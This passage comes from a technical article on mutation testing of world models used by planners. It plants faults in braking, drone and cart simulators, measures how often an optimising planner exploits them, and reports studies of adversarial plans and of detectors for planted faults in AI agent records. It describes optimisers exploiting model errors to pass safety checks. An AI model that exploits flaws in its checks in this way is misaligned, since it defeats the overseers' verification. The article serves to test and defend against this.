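Take a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The mutant assumes that the car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more, but the true minimum, in the reference model, is 6 m/s². In Fulton and Platzer's model, an experimenter could produce this fault by setting $B$ to 8 and lowering $d_{\max}$ from 2 to 0. The worst-case stopping distances are

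$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m in the mutant} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 33.3 \text{ m in the reference model}.$$

The mutant therefore approves a plan that starts braking 28 m from the obstacle. In the reference model's worst case, the car hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 28} = 8 \text{ m/s}.$$

At this speed, any plan that starts braking between 25 and 33.3 m away is an exploit. That interval is $v^2/48$ wide, so it grows from 8.3 m here to almost 19 m at 30 m/s. A planner that minimises travel time will brake as late as the mutant allows, just over 25 m from the obstacle, and the car may then hit it at almost 10 m/s. A planner that brakes gently from 80 m away never encounters the fault. In learned models too, Tian and colleagues found that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the working plan it replaced on all 82 problems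 where they could compare the two.

A single trial in the reference model may not reveal the exploit, because that model allows any braking rate from 6 m/s² upwards, and at 7.2 m/s² the car stops within 28 m. The experimenter therefore has to test the worst case or run the verifier on the plan in the reference model. Fellner, Tabaei Befrouei and Weissenbacher (2019), in *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties*, make a related distinction for tests of unpredictable systems. A test "potentially" kills a mutant if some of the mutant's possible outputs would reveal the fault, and "definitely" kills it if all of them would.

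### Permissive and conservative faults

Faults can also make a model too strict. Let $A(M)$ be the set of available plans that satisfy $S$ in $M$, and compare it with $A(M')$.

- A fault is permissive if $A(M')$ contains a plan that $A(M)$ does not. This is the same as being exploitable.
- A fault is conservative if $A(M)$ contains a plan that $A(M')$ does not, so the mutant rejects a safe plan.
- A mixed fault is both.
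- If the two sets are the same, the mutant is equivalent for this specification, even if it predicts different speeds or positions.

The last class is wider than the class of equivalent mutants in software, whose outputs never differ from the original's, because many changes to a model's output do not affect safety. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, tests chosen to catch as many mutants as possible exposed an average of 282 out of 311 when a changed output was enough, but only 239 when the tests had to cause a requirement to be violated.

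Suppose a drone is flying between two walls in a wind that pushes it to the right, but the mutant models the wind as pushing it to the left. This fault is mixed because the mutant approves some flights that pass dangerously close to the right-hand wall and rejects some safe flights near the left-hand one.

The operator alone does not determine the class. The RSS formula for the minimum gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

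or zero if this is negative. The follower has speed $v_r$, response time $\rho$, maximum acceleration $a$ and minimum braking $b_r$, and the leader has speed $v_f$ and maximum braking $b_f$. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, gives example values of $\rho = 0.3$ s, $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s, changing one value at a time gives the following gaps.

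| Change | Required gap | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 m | |
| Follower's minimum braking raised from 4 to 5 | 23.5 m | Permissive |
| Follower's minimum braking lowered from 4 to 3 | 51.8 m | Conservative |
| Leader's maximum braking lowered from 8 to 6 | 25.8 m | Permissive |
| Response time cut from 0.3 s to 0.1 s | 28.0 m | Permissive |

Lowering a braking rate by a quarter is a conservative error if the rate is the follower's and a permissive error if it is the leader's. Biasing constants at random will produce both kinds, and only the permissive errors can lead to exploits.

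For some operators, one class can be ruled out in advance. If the mutant allows only some of the runs that the reference model allows under each plan, as when an uncertainty range is narrowed, every plan that is safe in the reference model is also safe in the mutant, so the fault cannot be conservative. If the mutant allows all of the reference model's runs and perhaps more, as when a range is widened, the fault cannot be permissive, so a planner cannot exploit it. Mutants with widened ranges are therefore useful as controls, because any apparent exploit on them must come from a mistake in the experiment.

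Strauss and Mitsch apply the same principle to controllers, where restricting behaviour preserves safety. They prove that a general controller is safe in all the ways it might behave, and the proof carries over to any specific controller that behaves in one of those ways. If a world model restricts the environment's behaviour, however, a proof about the restricted environment does not carry over to the full one.

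This also reverses a rule from ordinary model-based testing. Fellner and colleagues describe a drinks machine that may serve either coffee or tea when asked for a drink. They classify a mutant that always serves coffee as equivalent, because the original could already do everything the mutant does. But suppose the machine is the environment and the specification requires that a certain customer never receive tea. A plan that orders this customer a drink is safe in the mutant but unsafe in the original, so the fault is permissive.

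Conservative faults are safer but have drawbacks. Koopman and colleagues note that people would probably not want to use a car that always kept the following distance it would need on an icy hill. A model with a strong conservative fault might also reject a manoeuvre that would have avoided an accident.

### Specifications with a probability threshold

Some specifications allow a small chance of harm. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model can return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, to cover cases where the right distribution is itself uncertain. Let $h_M(\pi)$ be the highest probability of harm that plan $\pi$ has under any of the distributions that $M$ allows, and let $\delta$ be the highest acceptable probability. The fault is exploitable if some plan in $\Pi$ satisfies

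$$h_{M'}(\pi) \le \delta < h_M(\pi).$$

Suppose a delivery vehicle may have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision per trip. Each hard stop causes a collision with probability 1 in 5,000 in the reference model and 1 in 10,000 in the mutant. If the stops are independent, the reference model allows trips with up to five hard stops, and the mutant allows up to ten. Trips with six to ten hard stops are exploits. If every available route has five or fewer hard stops, the mutant is equivalent to the reference model for this specification.

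A threshold also makes some exploits trivial. A plan with a 0.099% chance of harm in the mutant and 0.101% in the reference model counts as an exploit, although the two risks are almost the same. It therefore helps to record how far a plan exceeds the threshold, as well as whether it does. Similarly, in the braking example, the impact speed is more informative than whether a collision occurred.

### Hard cases for the definition

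A fault may lie where no plan can reach it. Suppose the experimenter deletes a wall too far along the track for the cart to reach in its eighty steps. No plan changes from unsafe to safe, so the mutant is equivalent for the specification. This equivalence depends on $\Pi$, so the fault may become exploitable if someone later allows plans of eight hundred steps. Unreachability is also hard to establish, because a planner may find no exploit in a thousand runs even though one exists. Bartocci and colleagues point out that no algorithm can identify every mutant irrelevant to a property, and the same difficulty arises with the models reversed.

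Other faults matter only for certain goals. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) give the example of a microwave oven that goes into an error state if started with the door open. A model checker looking for any violation will report that single action. But the action doesn't heat food, so a planner with that goal would not choose it. Shrinah and Eder therefore count a violation only if it occurs in a plan that reaches the goal and contains no shorter plan that would also reach it. They worry that designers who see irrelevant violations will restrict the model unnecessarily and block useful plans.

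Suppose a mutant of the oven heats food normally with the door open. If the goal is to heat food, the shortest plan in the mutant is just to start the oven, which causes an error in the reference model, so the fault is exploitable. If the goal is to close the door, a sensible plan never starts the oven, so the fault makes no difference. The definition can account for the goal by restricting $\Pi$ to plans that reach it in the mutant. Whether to also exclude plans with unnecessary steps depends on the planner. Shrinah and Eder limit their method to planners that never produce such plans, but a planner that samples actions at random might, so for that kind of planner they should stay in $\Pi$.

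A fault can also make the verifier reject every plan that sets the car moving towards the obstacle. This happens when the mutant's $d_{\max}$ is larger than $B$, because the brakes then cannot be relied on to slow the car. Such a fault is strongly conservative, so planning on the mutant will produce no exploits, but this is not evidence that the acceptance test or the planner works well. These mutants should be counted separately, because including them would make the exploitation rate look lower.

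A similar mistake can make the verifier approve every plan. Fulton and Platzer's program picks an arbitrary value for the disturbance and then aborts the run if the value is outside the range. If the mutant swaps the two ends of the range in this test, no value passes and every run aborts before the car moves. Since no run completes, the statement that the car stays behind the obstacle in every completed run is vacuously true, and the verifier can correctly prove it for any plan. Fellner and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring every state to have a successor and every mutant to accept the same input sequences as the original. A mutation test of world models should impose the same requirements, because otherwise some of its exploits will show only that a model with no completed runs satisfies any safety rule.

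A conservative error elsewhere can hide a permissive fault. Suppose the mutant uses a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² instead of 6 but also adds 10 m to every stopping distance. At 20 m/s it requires 35 m, which is more than the 33.3 m the car needs. The added 10 m makes up for the braking error only up to about 22 m/s. At 25 m/s the mutant requires 49.1 m but the car needs 52.1 m, so a planner can exploit the combined change if the car can go that fast. An experimenter can avoid having to untangle such combinations by planting only one fault in each mutant.

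The extra 10 m could instead be a safety margin that is also in the reference model. At 20 m/s the mutant then requires 35 m and the reference model 43.3 m. A plan that starts braking 40 m from the obstacle counts as an exploit, even though the car would stop 6.7 m short of it. Counting it makes sense because the margin protects the car from the braking fault only while it remains in place. If engineers later remove it so that the car can follow traffic more closely, the fault could cause collisions.

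## How to measure exploitation

An exploitable fault does harm only if the planner finds an exploit, so the experimenter has to run the planner to learn how often it finds one.

### The protocol

The experimenter chooses a set of tasks, such as starting positions and goals, and a random seed for each. The planner attempts each task once with the reference model, once with the mutant, and once with a control copy that has a harmless edit, using the same seed and search budget each time. The experimenter then replays each approved plan in the reference model and records whether it still passes and how well it scores. The exploitation rate is the fraction of runs on the mutant that end in an exploit. Runs that end without an approved plan stay in the denominator, but the experimenter should also count them separately, because the rate can be low simply because the planner rarely finishes.

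An exploit also has to depend on the fault. With one fault per mutant, the reference model is the mutant with the fault removed. The replay therefore shows whether the exploit depends on the fault, as long as the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same plan. A verifier that estimates risk from random simulations can approve an unsafe plan by chance, whichever model it uses. The runs on the reference model show how often this happens.

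Shared seeds keep random variation from being mistaken for an effect of the fault. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks, changing only the random actions that started its search. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and 48% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. Someone who ran the reference model and a mutant once each, with different seeds, could easily attribute a difference of that size to the fault.

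Even with shared seeds, the runs can diverge as soon as the two models' predictions differ. The planner may then prefer another candidate, sample around it and finish with a different plan, although the edit had nothing to do with safety. The control copy shows how much divergence of this kind to expect. Its edit should change some predictions without changing which plans are safe. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments with the cart, doubling the drag changed the predictions noticeably on every random run, but the planner earned exactly the same return as with the correct drag. A second control can carry an edit that changes no output, such as a renamed variable. Its runs should match those on the reference model exactly, and any difference points to a bug in the experiment.

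The runs on the reference model also show which tasks the planner fails even when the model has no fault. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three learned world models and the computing budget fixed and changed only how the planner sampled actions. Instead of drawing several independent actions for each model step, the planner drew one and held it throughout the step. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures therefore came from the search (38% at the lower end of the confidence interval), although someone looking only at the success rates might have blamed the models for all of them.

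### Chance or attraction

The planner may never query the part of the model that the fault altered. Its run is then identical on the mutant and the reference model, and it cannot find an exploit. This is weak evidence of safety, because the search may just have been poor. When Aguilar Martín let the cart's planner draw an independent random push at every step, the pushes largely cancelled out. No candidate plan reached the distant reward within the planning horizon, so the planner ranked the candidates the same with and without the wall. Holding each push for several steps solved the problem. An experimenter should therefore log whether the search reaches the altered part and separately count the runs in which it never does.

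If the planner reaches the altered part and returns an exploit, it may have done so by chance or because the fault made unsafe plans look better than safe ones. A natural baseline for distinguishing these cases is a random choice among approved plans. The experimenter generates candidate plans without optimizing them, keeps those that the mutant approves, picks one at random for each task and replays it in the reference model. The share that fail shows how often a planner would return an exploit if it ignored the scores.

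The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and needs 33.3 m to stop in the worst case, but the mutant's stopping distance is 25 m. If random plans start braking anywhere from 25 to 100 m before the obstacle, with equal probability, 11% start too late. A planner that minimises travel time starts too late every time, because it brakes as late as the mutant allows.

Here is an invented example with a whole set of tasks. Out of 50 driving tasks, the planner's chosen plan is an exploit in 30, and the randomly chosen approved plan is an exploit in 6. The rates are 60% and 12%, so about 24 of the planner's 30 exploits are more than random choice would explain. Because both methods attempted the same tasks, the experimenter can also compare them task by task. Suppose both produced an exploit on 4 tasks, the planner alone on 26 and the baseline alone on 2. If neither method were more prone to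 exploits, each of those 28 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 2 would then have a probability of about 3 in a million. (This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *Search or Scoring?* also uses to compare planners on paired tasks.)

If the baseline had produced 27 exploits to the planner's 30, the fault would be so broad that almost any approved plan had a good chance of hitting it. Optimization would have added little.

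The baseline should draw its random plans from candidates generated before the search begins. By the last round, the candidates have gathered around plans that the mutant scores too highly, so a random choice among them would produce nearly as many exploits as the planner does. Some tasks also lead through the altered part whichever model the planner uses, which the runs on the reference model show. For example, if a mutant overestimates the grip on an icy stretch of the only road, the planner will cross the ice with either model, and the fault only changes how fast it drives there.

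A random baseline can also correct the opposite mistake of treating an uninformative model as an exploited one. *Search or Scoring?* had a learned world model choose among 30 recorded action sequences for each of a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. At least one sequence worked in 95% of the tasks, but the model's choice worked in only 50%. A random choice worked in 45%, so the model's scores carried almost no information about which sequence to pick. The model did active harm only on the tasks where it ranked the sequences worst. On those, giving it more sequences to choose from reduced success from 42% to 32%.

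### The cost of a fault

The exploitation rate counts exploits but does not show how much each one matters. Aguilar Martín measures the cost of a fault as lost return:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{fault}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{true}}$ is the planner's average return when it uses the reference model, $J_{\text{fault}}$ is its average return when it uses the mutant, and $J_{\text{rand}}$ is the average return of random actions. All three returns are earned in the reference model on the same seeds. The ratio is 0 if the fault made no difference and 1 if the planner did no better than random actions. For the cart without a wall, the three returns were about 17.77, 0 and 0.53, which gives a ratio of 1.03.

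A ratio above 1 suggests that the planner did worse than random pushes, but this can be misleading because random pushes usually earn the cart almost nothing and occasionally earn a lot. In a larger set of 100 paired episodes, the planner with the faulty model beat random pushes in 86, although random pushes had the higher average return. The raw returns are therefore worth reporting beside the ratio.

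The cost can also be negative. When Aguilar Martín replaced the wall with a smooth patch of strong drag, the planner did better with a model that omitted the patch than with one that included it, giving a cost of −0.745. With the patch in its model, the planner predicted the slowdown near the end of its planning horizon, was too pessimistic about it and often settled for the smaller reward. $J_{\text{true}}$, the return of the same planner with a correct model, may therefore be well below the best possible return.

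*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) instead measures loss against the best possible result. It studies the design of genetic circuits, where engineers use a simulator that needs little computation to choose among thousands of designs, and a more detailed one to see how good the choice was. Flynn could score all 21,362 designs, so the loss is the difference between the best design and the chosen one, divided by the difference between the best and the worst. This works when all the options can be listed. In a mutation test, it would mix the effect of the fault with the planner's own search failures, which comparing the planner with itself avoids. Dividing by a range can also make a small difference look large. One choice in Flynn's results had a normalised loss of 0.87, close to the worst possible, but all the designs were so similar on that measure that the real difference was a factor of about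 1.2.

Lost return is also different from harm. A plan that breaks a safety rule to save time may lose no return if the reward does not include the rule. Lost return therefore complements the exploitation rate and severity measures such as impact speed, but cannot replace them.

### A bound from the planner's queries

Aguilar Martín proves an upper limit on the loss that depends only on how often the planner consults the model where it is wrong. Scale the returns so that they always lie between 0 and 1, and assume that everything the planner does is determined by its random seed and the answers it gets. Let $E$ be the set of states and actions for which the reference model $M$ and the mutant $M'$ give different answers. Let $q$ be the probability that the planner queries its model somewhere in $E$ at least once during an episode. Then

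$$|J(M) - J(M')| \le q,$$

where $J(M)$ and $J(M')$ are the average returns of the planner when it uses each model. The proof compares two runs.

1. Run the planner twice with the same seed, once with $M$ and once with $M'$. Carry out both runs' actions in the reference model, with the same random events.
2. Both runs start with the same query. If it lies outside $E$, the two models give the same answer, so the next query is also the same. This continues until a query falls in $E$.
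3. If no query in the episode falls in $E$, the two runs are identical from start to finish and earn the same return.
4. In every other episode, the returns differ by at most 1, because both lie between 0 and 1.
5. Those other episodes have probability $q$, so the average difference is at most $0 \times (1-q) + 1 \times q = q$.

Both runs have the same $q$ because they are identical up to the first query in $E$. Dividing the bound by $J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{rand}}$, measured on the same scale, gives an upper limit on the normalized loss in return. If the planner queries the faulty part in 10% of episodes, and the returns are 0.8 with the true model and 0.3 for random actions, the normalized loss is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

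The only property of the return that the proof uses is that it lies between 0 and 1. The proof therefore also works if the return is replaced by a quantity that is 1 when a run violates the safety specification and 0 otherwise. In that case, the fault raises the probability of a violation by at most $q$.

A low $q$ is reassuring, but a high $q$ is weak evidence of harm, because the bound doesn't measure whether the altered part decides the outcome. The planner may consult that part and then choose a plan that never goes there. In Beacon, a small game that Aguilar Martín built to have a damaging fault, $q$ is 1 but the actual loss is one half.

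High values of $q$ are also common, because most queries concern states that the planner only simulates. A search that simulates hundreds of candidate plans may enter the faulty part in almost every episode, even if the plans it carries out rarely do. In 20 episodes with the correct model, the cart never touched the wall, but the planner had to evaluate plans that would hit it in order to reject them. Estimating $q$ therefore requires a log of both the search and the path taken.

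The bound is usually uninformative for learned models. They are slightly wrong almost everywhere, so $E$ contains nearly every state and $q$ is close to 1. Excluding states with small errors from $E$ would break the proof, because a tiny difference in one output can change which of 200 candidates scores highest, and the two runs may differ completely after that.

### Search effort as a dose

The experimenter can run the planner at several levels of search effort on both the mutant and the control copy, recording the predicted score, actual score and exploitation rate at each level. If the planner tends to move toward the fault as it searches, more effort should widen the gap between predicted and actual scores more on the mutant than on the control. Testing at a single level can miss this effect, since a short search may stop before it reaches the fault.

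Liu and colleagues measured such a curve for a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent on the predicted cost. At 720 saved positions in a maze, they executed its plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps. The actual distance from the goal was 25.3, 23.0, 22.8 and 23.4, respectively, in the model's own units. Nearly all the benefit came from the first ten steps, while the model's underestimate of this distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

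The same model could still compare plans that nobody had optimized against it. When choosing among eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Among eight plans from the gradient search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance.

A curve on the mutant could also rise because long searches produce strange plans that do badly everywhere. Flynn ruled this out with a matched control. A search used the fast simulator for genetic circuits to choose designs with increasing effort, and Flynn scored the same designs on two detailed measures. The simulator's top-ranked design was bad on the first measure, the burden that a circuit places on the cell's growth, but was the best available on the second, how clearly the circuit's on and off states differ. More search effort raised the loss from 0.558 to 0.674 on the first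 measure and lowered it from 0.313 to 0.199 on the second. Because the designs were identical, the difference came from the simulator's error about growth.

A comparison between tasks in *Search or Scoring?* supports the same conclusion. The paper made a search four times larger and checked whether tasks with a bigger drop in predicted cost also had a bigger drop in real cost. On a block-pushing task, where the model's errors were small, the rank correlation was 0.51. On the robot-arm tasks, where its errors were large, the correlation was −0.10, even though the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks.

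Different kinds of effort can have different effects. Tian and colleagues found that longer searches made plans worse on the task with a door between two rooms, but tripling the number of candidates per round did not, with 45% success against 39% for the usual number. Flynn had language models propose the circuits. The loss rose from 0.602 to 0.742 when a model was given the simulator's scores and revised its designs over five rounds. It did not rise in the same way when a model only proposed more designs and the best was chosen by simulator score. Using a more capable planner is another way to increase the dose. The stronger of two language models got higher scores from the simulator and lost slightly more on the detailed measures. Anyone who reports a dose curve should therefore say what was increased.

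*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) adds a way to distinguish two patterns of damage. Its robots plan with a score learned from human preferences, so the error lies in the score and the dose is how strongly the planner favours high-scoring samples. In some settings, harder search lowered the true return but raised the learned score of the executed episode, because the planner had found states whose learned score was too high. In others, the learned score of the executed episode fell too. The plans scored well when the planner chose them, but the robot did not achieve those scores once the planner replanned. A mutation test can distinguish these patterns by recording the mutant's score for a plan when the planner chooses it and its score for the executed episode.

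### Plans as adversarial examples

The most detailed study of search effort, by Tian and colleagues, compares bad plans to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input optimized until a classifier confidently mislabels it, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks labelled a cat. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model wrongly predicts that it will reach the goal.

They count the problems a planner solves in at least one round of its search, and define its adversarial rate as the share of those that its final plan fails. On the door task, the cross-entropy method (CEM), the sampling planner described earlier, solved 122 of 148 problems in at least one round. Its final plans failed on 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%.

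After ten rounds of the search, on average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. After twenty rounds, only 44% was, so the planner was by then choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

The table lists the seven combinations of model, task and planner with the highest adversarial rates. The other planner in the table, MPPI, averages sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted costs. The last two columns show success without and with Tian and colleagues' repair.

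| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the end | Success | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, door | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, door | CEM | 122 | 64 (52%) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, two-joint arm | CEM | 137 | 64 (47%) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, door | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, moving a cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
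| LeWM, moving a cube | CEM | 152 | 25 (16%) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, door | CEM | 104 | 15 (14%) | 0.71 | 0.75 |

One defence is to detect bad plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this, measuring for each the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the door task, the predicted cost reached 0.51, and the distance of the predicted end state from the training data reached 0.47. Both describe the predicted future, which the planner has optimized to look like success whether or not the plan works. Scores based on the planned actions did a little better, at up to 0.63, because many bad plans on that task used unusually large actions. Limiting actions to the range of the training data raised the success rate on the door task from 0.39 to 0.52. The same limit did not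 help on the cube task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions in a way that the model mispredicted.

The repair checks whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. The world models predict one state for every block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same next state, so two consecutive states cannot reveal the individual actions, but on most of these tasks they do reveal the sum. Tian and colleagues trained a small network $g$ on real transitions to estimate that sum. For a plan with $H$ blocks, they then compute the mismatch

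$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \right\|^2,$$

where $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are the predicted states before and after block $t$, and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions planned for it. The planner minimises the predicted cost plus $\lambda r(a)$. This "round-trip check" makes the planner prefer a good plan to a bad one if the bad plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$, exceeds the model's mistaken preference for it. The check does not need to recognise a bad plan on its own.

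On the door task, the repair raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Stopping the search at its best round gave 0.56, and penalising disagreement among five versions of the world model gave 0.61. With twice as many rounds, success with the check fell to 0.65 on the door task, so a long enough search may weaken this defence as well. The repair also did not help where the adversarial rate was already low, and on one such task success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

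CEM solves 88% of the door problems without any repair if it searches for only ten rounds and can make a second plan after seeing where the first one led. A success rate for whole episodes can therefore hide how often a single long search goes wrong. The single search is the relevant case for a gatekeeper that approves a plan before anyone acts on it.

Tian and colleagues did not plant any of these errors, and they traced the cause only on the door task. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored position labels it moves only one. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised success to 0.82 and lowered the adversarial rate to 5%. To check whether extra training alone would have done this, they also fine-tuned the model on the original labels, which served the same purpose as a control copy with a harmless edit. On a separate set of 50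 problems, the success rate was 0.42 after fine-tuning on the original labels and 0.84 after fine-tuning on the corrected ones.

An experimenter could instead start with correct labels and deliberately halve the recorded movement, perhaps only near the door. They would then know which predictions were wrong before the search began, and could log the round in which the planner first used them. They could also test whether a check catches plans that rely on this fault, whereas Tian and colleagues could test only whether it catches failing plans in general. Planting the fault would also help explain the 26 door problems that CEM did not solve in any round. The adversarial rate excludes these problems, although the model's error may have misled the planner from the start. Running the same problems on the model without the fault would show how many of the failures it caused.

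*Search or Scoring?* came closer to planting errors by deliberately degrading a model. It kept the block-pushing tasks and the planner fixed while rounding the numbers inside the model's predictor more and more coarsely. At full precision, the model scored the planner's bad plan better than a known solution in 22% of the failures. The share rose to 80% with 6-bit numbers and 100% with 3-bit numbers. But rounding spreads errors throughout the model, so it cannot show which error a particular plan relied on.

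Altering labels plants a more specific fault, but retraining on the altered labels can also shift unrelated predictions. The control for such a fault therefore has to be a second model, retrained in the same way on the unaltered data.

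## Which checks catch a planted fault

A planner can exploit a planted fault only after someone has accepted the faulty model. Suppose an experimenter alters the cart's simulator so that pushing left moves the cart right. Planners would produce many exploits on this mutant, but the first random run would expose the error, so no engineer would hand the model to a planner. A mutant can represent an error that might still be in the real model only if it passes every check that the real model passed. Mutants that fail a check help measure that check, but their exploits do not belong in an estimate of the remaining risk.

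### What a check examines

Each check examines only part of a model, so whether a fault is detected depends on which check is used. Aguilar Martín gives an extreme case, a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players. A program for this game needs rules for how moves change the board and a function for what each player sees. A language model wrote the program from instructions that did not mention the hidden square. The program reproduced every sampled move, but its function for what the players see was right in only 2% of sampled cases. Sampling more moves would not have exposed the fault, because a test of moves never calls that function.

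A check also has to catch a fault in time. A runtime monitor would notice the wall missing from the cart's world model only when the cart hits it, which is too late if the collision is the harm. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault injection in AI agents that use software tools, describes the same problem. After an experimenter gives an agent false information, the agent's later steps may reveal the truth early, only after the agent has acted on the falsehood, or never, so the same fault can be easy to catch in one run and impossible to catch in another.

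A check can also detect a side effect of how a fault was planted, rather than the fault itself. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in records of AI agents' work to test programs that look for failures. In one set, the edits changed or removed the link between a step and the earlier step it relied on. This broke a pattern that every clean record followed, so a simple rule that looked only for the broken pattern found all the edits. A high detection rate on those records would not have been evidence that a program could find real failures.

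Zhao and colleagues therefore set five requirements for planted faults. A fault must match a documented kind of failure, and it must be hard to find by looking only for traces of the editing. Edited and clean runs must be statistically comparable, the labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Neither of their two sets met all five requirements, so they did not count the results on those sets as evidence.

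World models can contain similar traces. If an experimenter deletes the cart's wall but leaves the constant for its position in the code, a reviewer may spot the unused constant. Spotting it would not show that the reviewer could notice the absence of a wall the programmer had never thought of.

### How often random testing misses a fault

For a test that samples random runs, the chance of missing a fault follows from one number. Let $r$ be the fault's rarity, the probability that one random run triggers the part of the model where the fault lies. A run misses the fault with probability $1-r$. If the runs are independent, the probability that all $N$ of them miss it is

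$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-r)^N.$$

If the mutant is exact everywhere else, like the cart's simulator with its wall removed, this is also the probability that the mutant passes the test.

In one version of the cart experiment, the wall is eight units to the right of the centre of the track. Aguilar Martín simulated 30,000 random runs and found that 1.14% of them hit it, so $r = 0.0114$. An acceptance test with 40 runs misses the deleted wall with probability $0.9886^{40} \approx 0.63$. To bring this below 5%, the number of runs must satisfy

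$$N > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9886} \approx 261.3,$$

so the test needs 262 runs. For small $r$, a quick estimate of this number is $3/r$.

Moving the wall changes the rarity and with it the work required.

| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Runs for a miss chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 21 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 67 |
| 8 | 1.14% | 63% | 262 |
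| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | about 1,250 |

Rarity here is a probability per run, and each run of the cart has eighty steps. Only fresh runs count towards $N$, so rechecking a revised program against the same recorded runs, which is common when a language model writes the program, leaves $N$ unchanged. If a tester chooses each run based on the earlier ones, the miss probability becomes a product of factors $1-r_i$, where $r_i$ is the chance that run $i$ triggers the fault given that no earlier run did. The tester may be able to raise these chances by steering towards unexplored states.

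It is better to estimate $r$ from many runs and use the formula to calculate a mutant's chance of passing than to draw one sample of 40 runs and keep the mutant only if it passes. With the wall at 8, the result of that one sample depends largely on chance. A planted fault is fixed before anyone draws the acceptance sample, so the probability that it passes and a planner then exploits it is the miss probability times the exploitation rate. With the wall at 8, the planner drove into it in every episode, so this probability is about 63% for a 40-run test and 5% for a 262-run test.

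Engineers who do not know what is wrong with a model can use the same reasoning in reverse. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a random run reaches any faulty part of the model. If $\mu$ were larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, the model would have passed all $N$ runs with probability less than $e^{-\mu N} < \delta$. With 95% confidence, then, a model that passes 40 runs has $\mu$ below 7.5%, and one that passes 2,000 runs has $\mu$ below 0.15%. Aguilar Martín proves this for tests that detect every error they reach, provided the model was finished before the runs were sampled. The bound applies only to random runs, and a planner may reach the faulty parts far more often.

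### Separate acceptance samples

Language models that write world models often revise the program until it matches the sampled runs. Passing a check against those runs then shows only that the program fits the data used to write it.

The remedy is to draw a second sample after the program is finished. Suppose that whenever the $N_1$ runs used for writing miss the wall, the language model writes a program without one, and that such a program fails the second test exactly when one of its $N_2$ runs hits the wall. The two samples are independent, so the probability that both miss the wall and the faulty program gets through is

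$$(1-r)^{N_1} \times (1-r)^{N_2} = (1-r)^{N_1+N_2}.$$

With the wall at 8 and 40 runs in each sample, the predicted chance that both samples miss the wall is about 40%, compared with 63% for one sample. Aguilar Martín found that both samples missed it in 10 of 40 independent pairs, or 25%. The 95% interval is 14% to 40%, so the prediction is only just inside it.

This formula depends only on the total number of runs, so two samples of 40 give the same miss probability as one sample of 80. Splitting the runs helps with a different error, where the recorded runs include the hazard but the program represents it in a way that fits only those examples. Aguilar Martín collected 1,034 programs from earlier experiments and tested them on fresh runs. Of the 650 that had matched their original sample perfectly, 40 failed on the fresh runs, and 39 of those made mistakes only where a run met the hazard.

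A second sample can miss the same error as the first if neither reaches the states where the program is wrong. Four programs modeling a pendulum correctly included a stop that limits its swing, but also had a stop on the opposite side that should not exist. Three of the four passed both the fresh acceptance sample and a further 100 runs, because none of those runs reached the false stop. Comparing the programs with the true model over a dense grid of states and actions revealed the error in all four.

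The relevant $N$ for a planted fault depends on what the fault represents. If it represents an error that remains in a model after both writing and acceptance, the experimenter should count the runs from both stages.

### Faults that the sample missed

If a sample misses a fault, changing how the test scores the model does not help catch it. If none of the sampled runs reaches the wall, the programs with and without the wall make the same predictions on the sample, so they have the same accuracy, average error, likelihood and any other score computed only from those predictions. This holds for every way of learning a model, including neural networks and simple regression.

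A reason to prefer the program with the wall has to come from another source, such as a written specification or an engineer who knows the track. Zhao and colleagues make a related point about audits of AI agents, which can produce a poor score because the record contains too little information or because the method is weak. Here the problem is the record, so a better scoring method would not help.

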